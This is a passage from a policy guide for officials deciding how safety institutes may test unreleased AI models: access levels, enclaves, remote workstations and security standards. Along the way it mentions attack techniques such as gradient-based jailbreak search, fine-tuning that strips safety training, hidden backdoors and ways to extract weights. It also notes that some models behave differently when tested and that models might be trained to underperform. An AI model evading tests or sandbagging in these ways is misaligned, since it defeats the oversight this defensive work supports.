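An official can use the matrix to work out what could go wrong with a given kind of access, but not to decide whether to share something with one member, several or the whole Network. Thurnherr addresses that question in her 2025 paper on what the British and American institutes should share.

She applies two tests to information that would be useful to share. The first is whether it might include sensitive proprietary material, such as a company's trade secrets. The second is whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or increase the risks to national security.

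If both answers are no, the information belongs to the class she calls "No Brainers", which the institutes should share by default. Her examples include evaluation standards, definitions of an AI incident, and test software such as the British institute's Inspect. If either answer is yes, the information is "High Trust", and the institutes should not share it with the Network by default. Everything else is in a "Gray Area", where they decide case by case. Detailed test methods belong here, because they would help other institutes run the tests but could also help an attacker bring out the abilities being tested.

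Thurnherr classes access to a model before its release as High Trust, along with weights and other proprietary information, for two reasons. First, an institute that shared this access would be passing on something a company had lent it. If valuable information then reached a competitor, the company might refuse to lend its next model, and an institute that relies on voluntary agreements could do little about that. Second, sharing puts national security at risk, because each additional recipient makes a leak more likely and a rival state could use what leaked to catch up.

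She doesn't rule out sharing such access with particular trusted allies. Members of a network of ten differ in how well they protect secrets and in how much the developer's government trusts them, so a decision for all ten would have to suit the least trusted member, while a bilateral decision only has to suit one ally.

She acknowledges that her classes are broad. They also depend on conditions that may change, such as whether institutes gain the power to compel companies to share information. She treats pre-release access as a single category, so ten queries get the same label as a month of fine-tuning. She also writes about what two institutes should pass on, whereas in the invented case the developer would grant the access itself. If the developer agrees, the worry about losing its trust mostly disappears, but the risk of a leak remains.

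### Sorting the three requests

An official can combine all this in a threat model, a short written account of what needs protecting, who might go after it and how they could reach it. For the 20-person institute, the threat model should cover foreign intelligence services, criminals, commercial competitors, staff who make mistakes and, if the tests involve hacking, the AI model being tested. The institute must decide separately how strong an attacker it needs to be able to stop, based on what is at stake in each request.

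| Request in the invented case | Access level | Main risks | Thurnherr's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to the unreleased reduced-safeguard model | AL1 | Harmful use of the model, stolen logins, leaked test results | High Trust |
| Fine-tuning of that model | AL2 | Loss of the remaining safeguards, a dangerous new version, leaked methods for getting past filters | High Trust |
| 50,000 GPU-hours for work on a published model | None | Stolen logins, access that outlasts the project, misuse of the processors | Not covered |
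| 50,000 GPU-hours for work on the unreleased model | Depends on what the staff can see and change | All of the cluster risks, plus theft of the weights | High Trust |

Fine-tuning counts as AL2 only if the institute supplies its own examples and doesn't change the rest of the training method. If it also wants to write its own loss function, the request is AL3. The risk of manipulation depends on which copy of the model the institute changes. It is "high" in the matrix because a change to a shared model affects everyone who later uses it. If the provider sets aside a separate copy for the institute, a planted backdoor would stay in that copy, but the retrained model could still help with an attack.

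The GPU-hours fit the matrix least well, because its compute row concerns the machines on which a developer trains and runs its own model, while the institute is asking for time on a government's general research cluster. The "high" ratings for stolen logins and lingering access should still hold, since any large computer with outside users faces those risks. The "medium" rating for theft applies only if there is a secret model on the cluster. If the unreleased model did run there, a third party would be holding its weights, and the ratings for reading weights would be a better guide.

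### Narrowing a vague request

In its three requests, the institute lists what it wants to have, but not what it wants to find out. Hurel and colleagues recommend that testers ask only for the access their test needs, and that developers make it technically difficult to extract anything more. To apply this, the official first has to ask the institute what question the test should answer and who would act on the result.

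Suppose the institute replies that it wants to know whether the model could help someone with little training break into a hospital's computers. To test this, it needs a version that doesn't refuse to help with hacking, but the filters against biological weapons can stay on. Not all 20 staff need access. The request for queries might then cover only four named testers for 20 working days, with a limit on the number of queries and an agreed list of the results they may keep.

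The institute may not need fine-tuning. Testers often fine-tune a model to get past its refusals, and here the provider would already have removed the relevant ones. Fine-tuning could still reveal abilities that queries miss, and Charnock and colleagues consider it especially valuable when the developer's customers will be able to fine-tune the model. If customers won't be able to, the official could defer the request until the query results are in.

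The official should ask which models the institute will run on the cluster. The institute might answer that it wants 45,000 GPU-hours for experiments on a published model and 5,000 for the unreleased one. The cluster's owner can then consider the 45,000 hours without waiting for the developer. The other 5,000 hours of work could move to the developer's own machines, so no copy of the unreleased model would have to go to a third country.

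A request can be narrowed too far. At RUSI's meeting in May 2026, participants warned that tests through an ordinary interface were becoming less adequate, partly because some models recognise a test and change their behaviour. They thought testers might need the full chain of thought or a view of the model's internal workings to get representative results. Limiting a request to the safest possible queries could make an unsafe model appear safe, and the institute would then have taken on some risk without any benefit.

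Sometimes one kind of access can make up for another. Log-probabilities let a tester reach a statistically sound result with fewer queries, so a provider that can allow only a week of testing might offer them instead of more time. But Charnock and colleagues caution that such trades have limits. For example, a hidden backdoor is very hard to find with queries alone, even for a tester who has the full training data.

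The institute should therefore explain in its request why it could not answer its question with a lower level of access, and state which result would justify asking for more. In the hospital example, that result could be that the model does well on each step of an attack but fails whenever it has to combine them. The institute could then ask for fine-tuning access to find out whether a little training enables the model to combine the steps.

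## Choose how the member reaches the model

The institute in the invented case has narrowed its request to queries by four named testers, and the official has put off fine-tuning until the results are in. The next decision is where the model will run and how the testers will reach it. That choice determines what the institute must protect.

The official can propose a route but not impose one, because developers also decide what form of access to give, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes.

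### Five routes

The simplest route is the developer's interface. The institute's software sends prompts to the developer's servers and stores the answers on the institute's own computers. A developer can also give testers more access through an interface than customers get. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes research interfaces that let testers run almost any method on the model but do not let anyone copy the weights. In one version, testers write their code against a mock model and the developer then runs it on the real one. Such interfaces are hard to design because some of the numbers a tester might request would be enough to reconstruct parts of the model.

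A locked-down remote workstation is a computer on the provider's side that the tester operates from the office through a remote screen. The provider blocks copying and downloading, so prompts and answers stay on the workstation until someone releases them, though a tester can still photograph the screen. Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar setup for examining safety filters, with monitored sessions, access that expires and a log of what the tester did. Casper and colleagues do not discuss workstations, and how well such workstations suit AI testing is mostly a matter of inference.

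Testers can also travel to the provider's premises and work in a secure room, where the provider may let them examine the whole model. Casper and colleagues compare this with nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Working on site is more flexible than working through an interface, but it requires travel and staff time, and the American export rules on foreign nationals still apply.

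An enclave is a protected area of a computer's processors. The developer sends in the weights, the institute sends in its questions, and neither can read what the other has sent.

Finally, the provider can transfer the weights to the institute, which then runs the model on its own machines. This is rare. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that evaluators who obtain frontier weights tend to have close relationships with the developer, for example as its employees. They know of no outside evaluator who received an unprotected copy so that a test could be kept secret. The provider cannot reliably confirm that a recipient has deleted every copy.

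| Route | Who holds the weights | Who holds prompts and results, and what the provider can observe | What the member must secure | Tests lost or weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's interface | Provider | Both hold them; the provider can observe every prompt and answer | Logins, test questions, all stored answers | Most tests of the model's internals, unless the interface offers them |
| Remote workstation | Provider | Provider's side holds them, and the member keeps released results; the provider can also observe the tester's actions | Logins, the devices and room used for sessions, released results | As for the interface; the member's own tools are harder to use |
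| Provider's premises | Provider | As for the workstation | Staff conduct, notes, released results | Few in principle; long tests are costly |
| Enclave | Provider, with a temporary copy in protected memory | Member holds them; the provider can observe the agreed code and any results the parties agree to share | Test questions, keys, released answers | Improvised tests; fine-tuning and internals, unless the parties build them in |
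| Transfer of weights | Provider and member | Member holds them; the provider observes nothing | Everything, including the weights | None in principle, but the member needs enough processors and the developer's code |

### What queries alone can miss

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. Testers can try only a tiny share of a model's possible inputs, chosen by judgement, so they can easily miss a rare failure, such as a backdoor triggered by one odd phrase. They also cannot study the model separately from its filters. A developer who knows the questions can correct the model's answers to them and leave the underlying flaw in place.

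Deeper access allows a more systematic search. Gradients show how a small change to the input would change the output, so a program can use them to search for a harmful prompt instead of guessing. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed on open models, where researchers had gradients, and then tried on the closed ones. Fine-tuning shows a tester what a thief could do with the weights. In some models, fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples has almost entirely undone the safety training.

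Access to internals can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. With queries alone, the tester can only report that no pandering turned up. Showing that the model's internal state contains no information about whether the user is conservative or liberal would be much stronger evidence. Casper and colleagues concede that the methods for showing this are imperfect.

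*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends queries as the minimum for an informative audit because they show how the system would behave in practice, work on any kind of model and carry less risk than deeper access. This doesn't rule out the case for deeper access, because how much the institute learns from queries depends on the result. If the model in the invented case breaks into a simulated hospital network, the institute has its answer, but if the model fails, the institute still doesn't know whether it lacks the ability or the testers asked in the wrong way.

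Research from 2025 strengthens the case for deeper access. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which attacks on a model's internals uncovered dangerous abilities that prompts had missed. They also point out that testers with three weeks or less usually have no time to design new methods or repeat failed tests. A secure route that takes a week to set up can therefore weaken a test if the provider counts that week as testing time.

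*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports a "solidified academic consensus" that deeper access allows more scrutiny. That consensus does not establish how much a tester loses by relying on queries. Much of the evidence comes from open models, and developers of closed ones often restrict outside testers to queries, as Charnock and colleagues note. The official can be fairly confident that restricted access makes tests worse, but has no measure of that loss to weigh against the security risk.

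### Hiding the test from the provider

The member may have secrets too. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes a "mutual privacy problem", in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. It finds that most proposals for secure testing protect only the developer.

A tester has several reasons to hide the questions. If they end up in the training data of a later model, a high score may only show that the model has seen them before. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of 31 models. A developer could also cheat. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which programmed its cars to recognise an emissions test. An AI developer usually knows when a test is taking place, so it wouldn't need to detect one. *Flexible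 Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) raises the possibility of a developer training a model to do badly on particular dangerous tasks. A government institute's questions may also be dangerous or classified, for instance if they contain details of a weapon.

Ordinary queries expose all of this, because the developer's servers must read a prompt to answer it. Some developers offer not to keep customers' data, but Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether the offer covers outside evaluations or whether anyone could verify it. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) reply for Google in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that such promises, backed by contracts, "have long kept external test prompts confidential". A member that accepts such promises for ordinary questions might still reject them for classified ones.

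The provider has legitimate reasons to see the prompts. It can check that testers are staying within the agreed limits, and with a reduced-safeguard model the prompt log may be its best means of noticing misuse. Seeing the prompts might also allow it to help the testers. After an outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues respond that developers could provide much of this help by giving testers more information about the model, although testers would then spend time rediscovering things the developer already knows.

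The easiest arrangement is for an institute to split its test questions into a set it sends to the model and a reserve it holds back. ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, has a "semi-private" set for commercial models and a fully private set kept away from the developers' interfaces. The institute can do the same and treat every question it sends as partly exposed. The reserve stays fresh for a later model, but the institute learns nothing from it about the current one.

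Another option is a trusted third party that receives both the model and the questions, runs the test and reports the result. *TRUCE* (2024) describes this arrangement alongside enclaves. Both sides have to trust the third party because it sees everything, and the developer gives up some control. Between governments, the institute in the developer's country could be the third party if the two states already exchange classified material. However, it might not be neutral, since its government may want to learn the result first.

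### What an enclave proves

Companies routinely encrypt data on disks and in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt it to work on it. According to ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, the operator of a cloud service can then read the memory of its customers' machines without restriction. Confidential computing, the general name for enclave technology, is meant to close this gap. Trask and colleagues describe how a test would run:

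1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip and publishes a certificate, so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory.
3. As each layer of software loads, the machine computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software does. The chip signs the fingerprints in a report called an attestation.
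4. The developer and the tester each compare the fingerprints with those of the software they agreed to. If they match, the developer sends in the weights and the tester sends in the questions, both over encrypted connections.
5. The enclave runs the code that both sides have approved, releases the results to whoever is supposed to receive them, and shuts down.

The attestation proves that a genuine chip is running particular software, but someone still has to read the software to establish that it is harmless. This is difficult when both sides want to keep parts of their code secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out some passages while a program checks that the hidden parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.

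Even then, both sides are trusting the chip maker and the cloud operator not to collude against them. Enclaves have also had flaws. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues mention earlier attacks that inferred secrets from side effects of a computation or deliberately caused hardware faults. They warn that in a large cluster the timing of messages between processors might reveal details of the model.

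An enclave does not guarantee that the model being tested is the one the developer will later release, though Bucknall and colleagues think cryptography may eventually be able to link the two. It also does not protect answers after they reach the tester, so an institute that receives instructions for an attack has to guard them like any other dangerous document. The institute still needs permission from its own government's security authority to put classified questions into an enclave on a commercial cloud.

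### Enclaves in practice

UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, ran a first trial in 2024. They used GPT-2, a small public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset, so neither side risked exposing a real secret. With everyone on a call, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, including just over one minute of computing time. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025), the tester could see the model's architecture, and Anthropic could see the evaluation code but not the questions.

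The pilots that Google announced in August 2026 involved real secrets. The Singaporean institute, a Network member, and AVERI, an American evaluation organisation, each tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished prompts. AVERI's prompts, which no model had processed before, covered weapons, cyberattacks and other hazards. Neither tester could see the weights, and Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

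Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, acknowledge the gaps. Google found it too much work to rebuild the model from open-source parts, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Outsiders cannot fully reproduce the operating system from its source code, and Google's own services checked and signed the attestation. The testers wanted to hide their questions from Google but relied heavily on it, because it owned the model, ran the cloud and vouched for the enclave. A member with more sensitive questions should ask for a different cloud operator or an independent verifier.

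Flash Lite ran on a single processor. For the largest models, developers would need to connect many protected machines, which Trask and colleagues describe as their next step. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, came closer to that size when it ran GLM-5.1, a model with published weights and about 744 billion parameters, on eight processors in an enclave and read its internal activations. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the protection made the work 33 to 38% slower. Both writers represent Tinfoil, whose enclave service Pour Demain used. A test that takes a third longer is still practical, and most of the delay arose because the tool for reading activations makes the main processor send instructions one at a time over an encrypted link. Ordinary use of a model in an enclave is about 5 to 7% slower.

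Enclaves have worked with a very large public model and with a smaller secret one, but there is no public case of an outside tester using an enclave on a developer's largest unreleased model. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* calls the underlying hardware technology production-ready, but says the part that would let testers study a model's internals safely is a design that still needs to be built and tested.

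### The routes for the invented case

For the queries, the official should propose a locked-down workstation on the developer's side. If the four testers used the ordinary interface, thousands of answers about breaking into hospitals would end up on the institute's office computers. With a workstation, the answers stay with the developer, which already has to protect the weights it holds. The simulated hospital network can run there too, cut off from the internet.

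The developer will be able to see the questions. The institute can probably accept this, because it has no cleared staff and should not be holding classified questions. It can ask the developer to promise in writing not to train on the prompts, and it can hold back some questions for the next model. An enclave would hide the questions better, but the pilots used fixed lists of prompts, and testers studying a cyberattack need to adapt to each result. Hiding the prompts would also make it harder for the developer to notice misuse of the model.

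The developer might hold back an unwelcome result when it checks what leaves the workstation. The agreement should therefore say that scores and error counts always go to the institute, and that the developer may remove only trade secrets and dangerous detail.

If the query results justify fine-tuning, the developer should run the training on a separate copy of the model. The institute supplies the examples and tests the new version through the same workstation, and the developer deletes the copy at the end. Under this arrangement, the institute can't design its own training method or look inside the model. If it needs to do either, two testers could spend a week on the developer's premises. An enclave is less suitable because the pilots only ran finished models, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes as the easier use of the technology.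 Transferring the weights would allow further tests, but the institute hasn't asked a question that requires those tests.

The choice of route changes what the institute itself has to protect. If it held a copy of the weights, it would have to protect a file that a foreign intelligence service might want to steal, on machines that its 20 staff would have to run and monitor. With the workstation, it has to protect four logins, the devices and room the testers connect from, and a short file of released results. The developer can close the logins itself when the 20 days end.

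The institute still has some risks to manage. Someone who steals a login can use the model until the developer notices, and a tester can remember or photograph what is on the screen. The institute's office security certificate may cover some of these risks, but it is little evidence of whether the four testers are trustworthy.

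## Set the level of protection the member must meet

The four testers in the invented case will never hold a copy of the model, so the official doesn't need to know whether their institute could protect one. Other members will ask for more access, and some providers may want every member to meet the same high standard, whatever access it receives. To set a level that fits the request, the official first has to decide how strong an attacker the member should be able to stop.

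### RAND's five security levels

RAND, an American research organisation, published the best-known scale for this in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from cracking a password to an armed break-in. It sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and abilities, and defined a security level for each, from SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, can probably keep out attackers of the third class, such as criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees.

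For each level RAND also suggests a minimum set of measures, of which these are examples:

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Staff | Premises | Networks and access | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic security training for new staff | An ordinary cloud provider's data centre | Multifactor login, a log of who opened the weights | Modern devices that block some malicious code |
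| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Regular training, fake phishing emails | Guards, cameras, a visitor log | Weights on servers only, physical security keys for login, an outside penetration test | A record of every device on the network |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | A programme to detect insider threats | Two locked doors or checkpoints on every route to the machines, sweeps for hidden devices | Weights reachable only through software that makes copying hard | Machines used only for weights and their security |
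| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Occasional integrity tests | More guards, no personal devices near the weights | Isolated storage for the weights | Physical limits on how fast data can leave, protected processors |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | Supervision of everyone who enters | Heavier guarding, rigorous device inspections | A completely isolated network | Formally verified key components, very few trusted suppliers |

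The levels are cumulative. Strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another, since guarding a building does not stop an attacker from logging in remotely with a stolen password.

SL2 consists mostly of ordinary good practice, applied everywhere. It does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 deals with them mainly by reducing the number of people who can reach the weights and controlling what those people can do. Controlling what they can do is difficult, because a user who runs a function that returns a single weight often enough will end up with the whole model. RAND warns that an engineer could also extract the weights through a function that runs the model with any loss function the user chooses. Some testers with white-box access want such a function, so a provider at SL3 would have to restrict their choice of loss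 function or supervise them closely.

At SL4 the organisation builds protection for the most important points into hardware instead of relying on software alone. It also needs four independent layers of security, up from two at SL3, because a state may know of software flaws that nobody else has discovered. SL5 requires eight. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to reach, and thought achieving it would probably require help from the national security community.

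Personnel measures matter even when all employees are loyal. RAND points out that a foreign agent can pose as someone whose aims an employee shares. An employee who thinks AI progress is too fast, for example, might agree to help a supposed campaigner slow it down. A safety institute would be an obvious target for this approach. Background checks won't reveal such a weakness in someone with a clean record, so the institute also has to train its staff to recognise the approach and report it.

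The scale covers only the theft or copying of weights, not tampering or the misuse of legitimate access. Someone who stole a tester's login could use a reduced-safeguard model even if its servers were perfectly guarded. RAND also mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state acting in secret, and says that weights will be much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic targets. A provider that sends weights abroad should therefore consider the host government as well as outside attackers.

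### Uses and revisions since 2024

RAND wrote the scale partly to fill a gap in company policies. In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a framework that ties a model's abilities to the safeguards it needs. Such frameworks often named the attackers a model should be safe from, but according to RAND they did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures. RAND aligned its levels with these frameworks and offered the lists of measures as a rough blueprint.

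The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is less specific. According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation, the right security measures depend on a "Security Goal" that the developer specifies. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says the measures have to cover cyberattacks, physical security and insiders, and give the model "an adequate level of cybersecurity" throughout its life. The word "adequate" doesn't give an official a specific level to copy. The code is voluntary, and its safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk (European Commission, 2025), so it does not bind an institute that tests those models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the code may shape expectations worldwide, so it could still influence what providers ask for.

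RAND has since adapted its scale to cover the techniques that developers use to build better models. Its *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 ways to steal these techniques and proposes five new levels. Unlike weights, which can take up terabytes, some techniques can be explained in a short conversation or read off a screen. The same is true of much of what a tester learns. A limit on how fast data can leave a building would stop someone from copying a large model, but not from remembering how to get past its filters.

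The most detailed work since 2024 covers the highest level, SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from frontier developers. It describes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts, years ahead of public knowledge, who spend several years and up to $1 billion on the operation. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on what takes longest, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

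The proposed network has no connection to the outside world. The weights are kept in even more isolated areas inside it, each in a single building, with a physical limit on how much data can leave. The buildings follow the American rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, including entrances that admit one person at a time and shielding against stray radio signals. Staff are divided into five tiers, with vetting that ranges from basic checks for the lowest to interviews with the person and their references for the highest. Only people in the highest tier may enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and even they may not be there alone.

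The draft would make it much harder for outsiders to test a model. Every place with access to the network, including a remote office, has to meet all the SL5 requirements. A developer that adopted the draft for an unreleased model could no longer let an institute connect from a locked room in another country unless that room met the same standard. Testers would probably have to travel, and the developer would still have to decide whether to escort them or vet them itself.

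Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a company can vet people well enough without government help, and whether anyone can secure long-distance connections against the strongest states. A government institute may be better placed than the developer on vetting, because its staff can apply for security clearances.

### What general standards cover

Many organisations already hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. A certified organisation must assess its risks, decide how to treat them, assign responsibility and keep checking that its measures work. The standard lists possible measures covering staff, premises and technology, but the organisation chooses those that fit its risks and can leave out others if it gives reasons. The organisation also decides which offices and systems the certificate covers.

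NIST SP 800-171 is more prescriptive. It is an American standard for companies, universities and others that hold sensitive but unclassified government information on their own systems. Its requirements include access control, logging, staff screening, physical protection and incident response. A member outside the United States may never have had to meet it, though its own government may have a similar standard.

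RAND's SL3, SL4 and SL5 each include a general standard as only one item on a longer list of measures. SL3 adds 40 measures to those of the lower levels, one of which is SP 800-171 "or equivalent". SL4 adds FedRAMP High, the strictest of the main American standards for government cloud services, and SL5 adds protection equivalent to that for top secret intelligence.

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is weak evidence that a laboratory can protect model weights. It may cover the office network but not the machines that would run the model. The standard also doesn't specify an attacker, so an institute that worried mainly about lost laptops and one that worried about foreign spies could both pass. RAND criticises flexible frameworks in general for this, saying they can leave organisations with "wildly different conceptions" of what good security requires. And because the standard was written for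 information of every kind, it has no specific rule requiring that users reach a model only through software that prevents copying, or limiting how quickly data can leave a server.

The certificate is still useful evidence. An institute that holds one probably knows who has which account, removes accounts when people leave, and has a plan for a breach. These practices help prevent stolen passwords from being misused and access from outlasting a project, two of the risks most likely to affect an institute that only sends queries. The official should ask for the document that defines what the certificate covers and the list of measures the institute chose, and check both for gaps.

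A standard written for AI is not necessarily stricter. The British government's voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI is to serve as the basis for a global standard, ETSI TS 104 223. Sotiropoulos, in *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, describes the code's provisions as a baseline for various types of AI system. A baseline that also has to suit an ordinary company's chatbot is unlikely to protect a frontier model's weights adequately.

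### How strict the requirement should be

One reason for a strict requirement is that capable states have severely breached even organisations that invested heavily in security. RAND's examples include American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft. RAND also says that most advanced operations go on for years before anyone discovers them, so an institute with no known breach may still have had one. A thief will also look for the least protected copy, so if a developer guards its weights at SL3 and sends them to an institute at SL1, the weights are only protected at SL1.

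Attackers are also getting better tools. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which proposes a national effort to reach SL5 in the United States, Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with fewer resources more dangerous. RAND's levels are based on what each class of attacker could do in 2024, so a criminal group with a good model may now be able to do some of what only a state could do then. Officials who adopt the levels should set a date to review them.

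Full compliance, however, would be hard for a small organisation. Even SL2 requires a qualified security team on call at all hours. SL3 adds a well-funded, elite outside team to attack the system, and security staff with experience of state hackers. A 20-person institute that tried to do all this itself would have few people left to test models. Recruiting the security staff would also take time, and the model might be publicly released before they started.

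Hurel and colleagues warn that security concerns, whether real or only perceived, may be stifling outside evaluation. The paper cites research that found some companies gave outsiders almost no access to unreleased models, and an argument that overly strict policies could "centralise power and stifle critical research". It proposes matching the protection to the particular test. Denying an institute access prevents leaks, but it also prevents the institute from finding a dangerous ability that the developer missed.

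Experts disagree about how much protection is enough. RAND found broad agreement on SL1 and SL2 and some differences over SL3. On SL4 and SL5, opinions ranged from believing that SL3 measures would stop any attacker to believing that no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. Some experts insisted that at most a few dozen people should be able to reach the weights, while others thought such a limit unnecessary or impractical. An official who demands SL4 is therefore requiring measures whose value experts dispute, and they disagreed most about those that would most harm productivity and collaboration.

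Governments face a similar choice when they decide how to make developers themselves more secure. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, another RAND report, studied seven American security schemes in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and used them to compare four approaches:

- A law could impose binding standards on all developers of high-risk models. It would allow the strictest requirements, including protection against states, and would cost the industry most.
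- The government could make security a condition for selling AI to federal agencies. Developers could avoid the requirement by not selling to them, so very strict terms might drive some away.
- An industry body could certify its members. Its rules would probably fit the way developers work but might be weak, because it would need companies to join.
- Developers could continue to regulate themselves while the government helped with standards, intelligence, penetration tests and staff vetting. This would impose no burden but would improve security only in places.

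The Network resembles the voluntary schemes, so a requirement that most members cannot meet would probably lead to fewer tests. The government help in the fourth approach could also suit institutes, because a member's government could vet the member's testers and check its security by trying to break into its systems, at little cost to the institute.

Mitch and colleagues also recommend proportionality, which means fitting the requirements to an organisation's risk and capacity. With shared models, an organisation can have high risk and low capacity. A small institute has little capacity, but the weights it holds are worth as much to a thief as they would be anywhere else. Its limited capacity is therefore a reason to choose an access route that gives it less to protect, not to accept weaker protection for the weights.

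### Whether members should do better than developers

There is little public evidence of how well developers protect their models. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on data centres and model weights from the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few of the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4. The speaker also said that none of this is publicly stated. Some developers may have improved since the talk, but a task force that hopes to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029 presumably doesn't think anyone has reached it yet.

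If the estimate is roughly right, requiring members to meet SL4 before they receive any access would mean that a small public body must have better security than the company that built the model. This makes little sense for an institute that only has logins, because an attacker who wanted the weights would go to the developer, where they are easier to steal.

The case for strictness is stronger when the institute would hold weights. A second copy gives thieves a second target, even if both copies are equally well guarded. An institute that works with several developers may also hold several models in one place. And a government might reasonably think that the developer's own security is too weak for what the model can do.

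These are mostly arguments against making another copy. If the institute does need one, the institute should meet at least the developer's own level of security. The developer should have to state that level, at least in confidence to the two governments. A provider that demands SL4 from others but will not say what level it has achieved may be using security as an excuse for a refusal it would have made anyway.

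### From sensitivity and route to protection

The following table is an illustration, not an official standard, and no provider is known to use it. RAND designed its levels for model weights, so the rows on results and accounts include individual measures from those levels without requiring a whole level.

| What the member has | Sensitivity | Route | Protection on the member's side |
|---|---|---|---|
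| Stored scores and error counts | Low, unless they reveal a serious weakness | Any | Ordinary office security: multifactor login, encrypted disks, access only for those who need it |
| Stored answers or notes with dangerous detail | High | Any route that lets the member keep them | A separate encrypted machine, named readers, a deletion date, and SP 800-171 or a national equivalent |
| Accounts for an unreleased model with normal safeguards | Medium | Developer's interface | Devices managed to SL2, physical security keys, accounts that expire |
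| Accounts for a reduced-safeguard model | High | Remote workstation | As above, plus background checks, a locked room without phones, and two testers at each session |
| Permission to fine-tune that model | High | Remote workstation, with training on the developer's machines | As above, plus the developer's approval of the examples and the training method |
| Weights of an unreleased model | Very high | Transfer to the member | The developer's own level, and never less than SL3 |
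| Weights of a model that could greatly help a state's hackers or weapons programme | Extreme | Transfer to the member | At least SL4 and no less than the developer's own level, otherwise no transfer |

The required protection rises most between accounts and weights, because a provider can close a stolen account but cannot recall copied weights. The institute therefore has to prevent theft of the weights, whereas for an account it may be enough to notice the theft quickly and report it.

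The minimum of SL3 for weights also follows from RAND's definitions, because SL2 does not cover insiders and any institute that receives weights has insiders. The table omits SL5 because no member can currently meet it. If a model seems to need SL5, the governments should keep its weights where they are.

### What the four testers need

In the invented case, suppose that the institute's office certificate is for ISO/IEC 27001 and covers its staff accounts, laptops and main office. The table puts the testers in the row for accounts on a reduced-safeguard model. The certificate helps with the account management, but the official should set further conditions before the first session:

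1. The institute's government carries out background checks on the four testers. The other 16 staff don't need them for this project.
2. Each tester gets a laptop used for nothing else and a physical security key. The institute plugs in only equipment it has bought for the purpose, since RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full control of a device.
3. The testers connect from one locked room, in pairs, and leave their phones outside.
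4. The released results go on one encrypted machine. The institute keeps a list of who may read them and deletes them on an agreed date.
5. The institute reports a lost key or a suspicious login to the developer at once, at any hour, and the developer names someone who can close the account immediately.

Meeting these conditions requires some equipment, a suitable room and four background checks. The checks could take longest, so the official should ask for them first. If the developer insists on full security clearances, the institute can seek them for only the four testers.

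A foreign intelligence service might still steal a login. Even one evening with a reduced-safeguard model could matter, given how quickly GPT-6.2 Astra completed the British test. The developer can reduce this risk better than the institute can, by opening the accounts only during agreed hours, requiring both testers to log in, watching the session, and stopping it if the prompts have nothing to do with hospitals.

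If the official later approves fine-tuning, the testers can use the same room and laptops. The institute would need a much higher level of protection only if it asked for the weights, and the office certificate would be very little evidence of that protection. Before anyone plans an SL3 laboratory for 20 people, the official should suggest that the testers visit the developer's premises instead.

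## Set the conditions for using shared compute

The institute now needs 45,000 of the 50,000 GPU-hours it requested on another member's cluster, all for work on a published model. No secret model will run on the cluster, so its owner has little reason to demand the protection that secret weights need. The owner still has to decide who may log in, what they may run and what may leave the cluster. If the institute tests AI agents there, the owner also needs to know that the agents can't get out.

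### Who may use public compute

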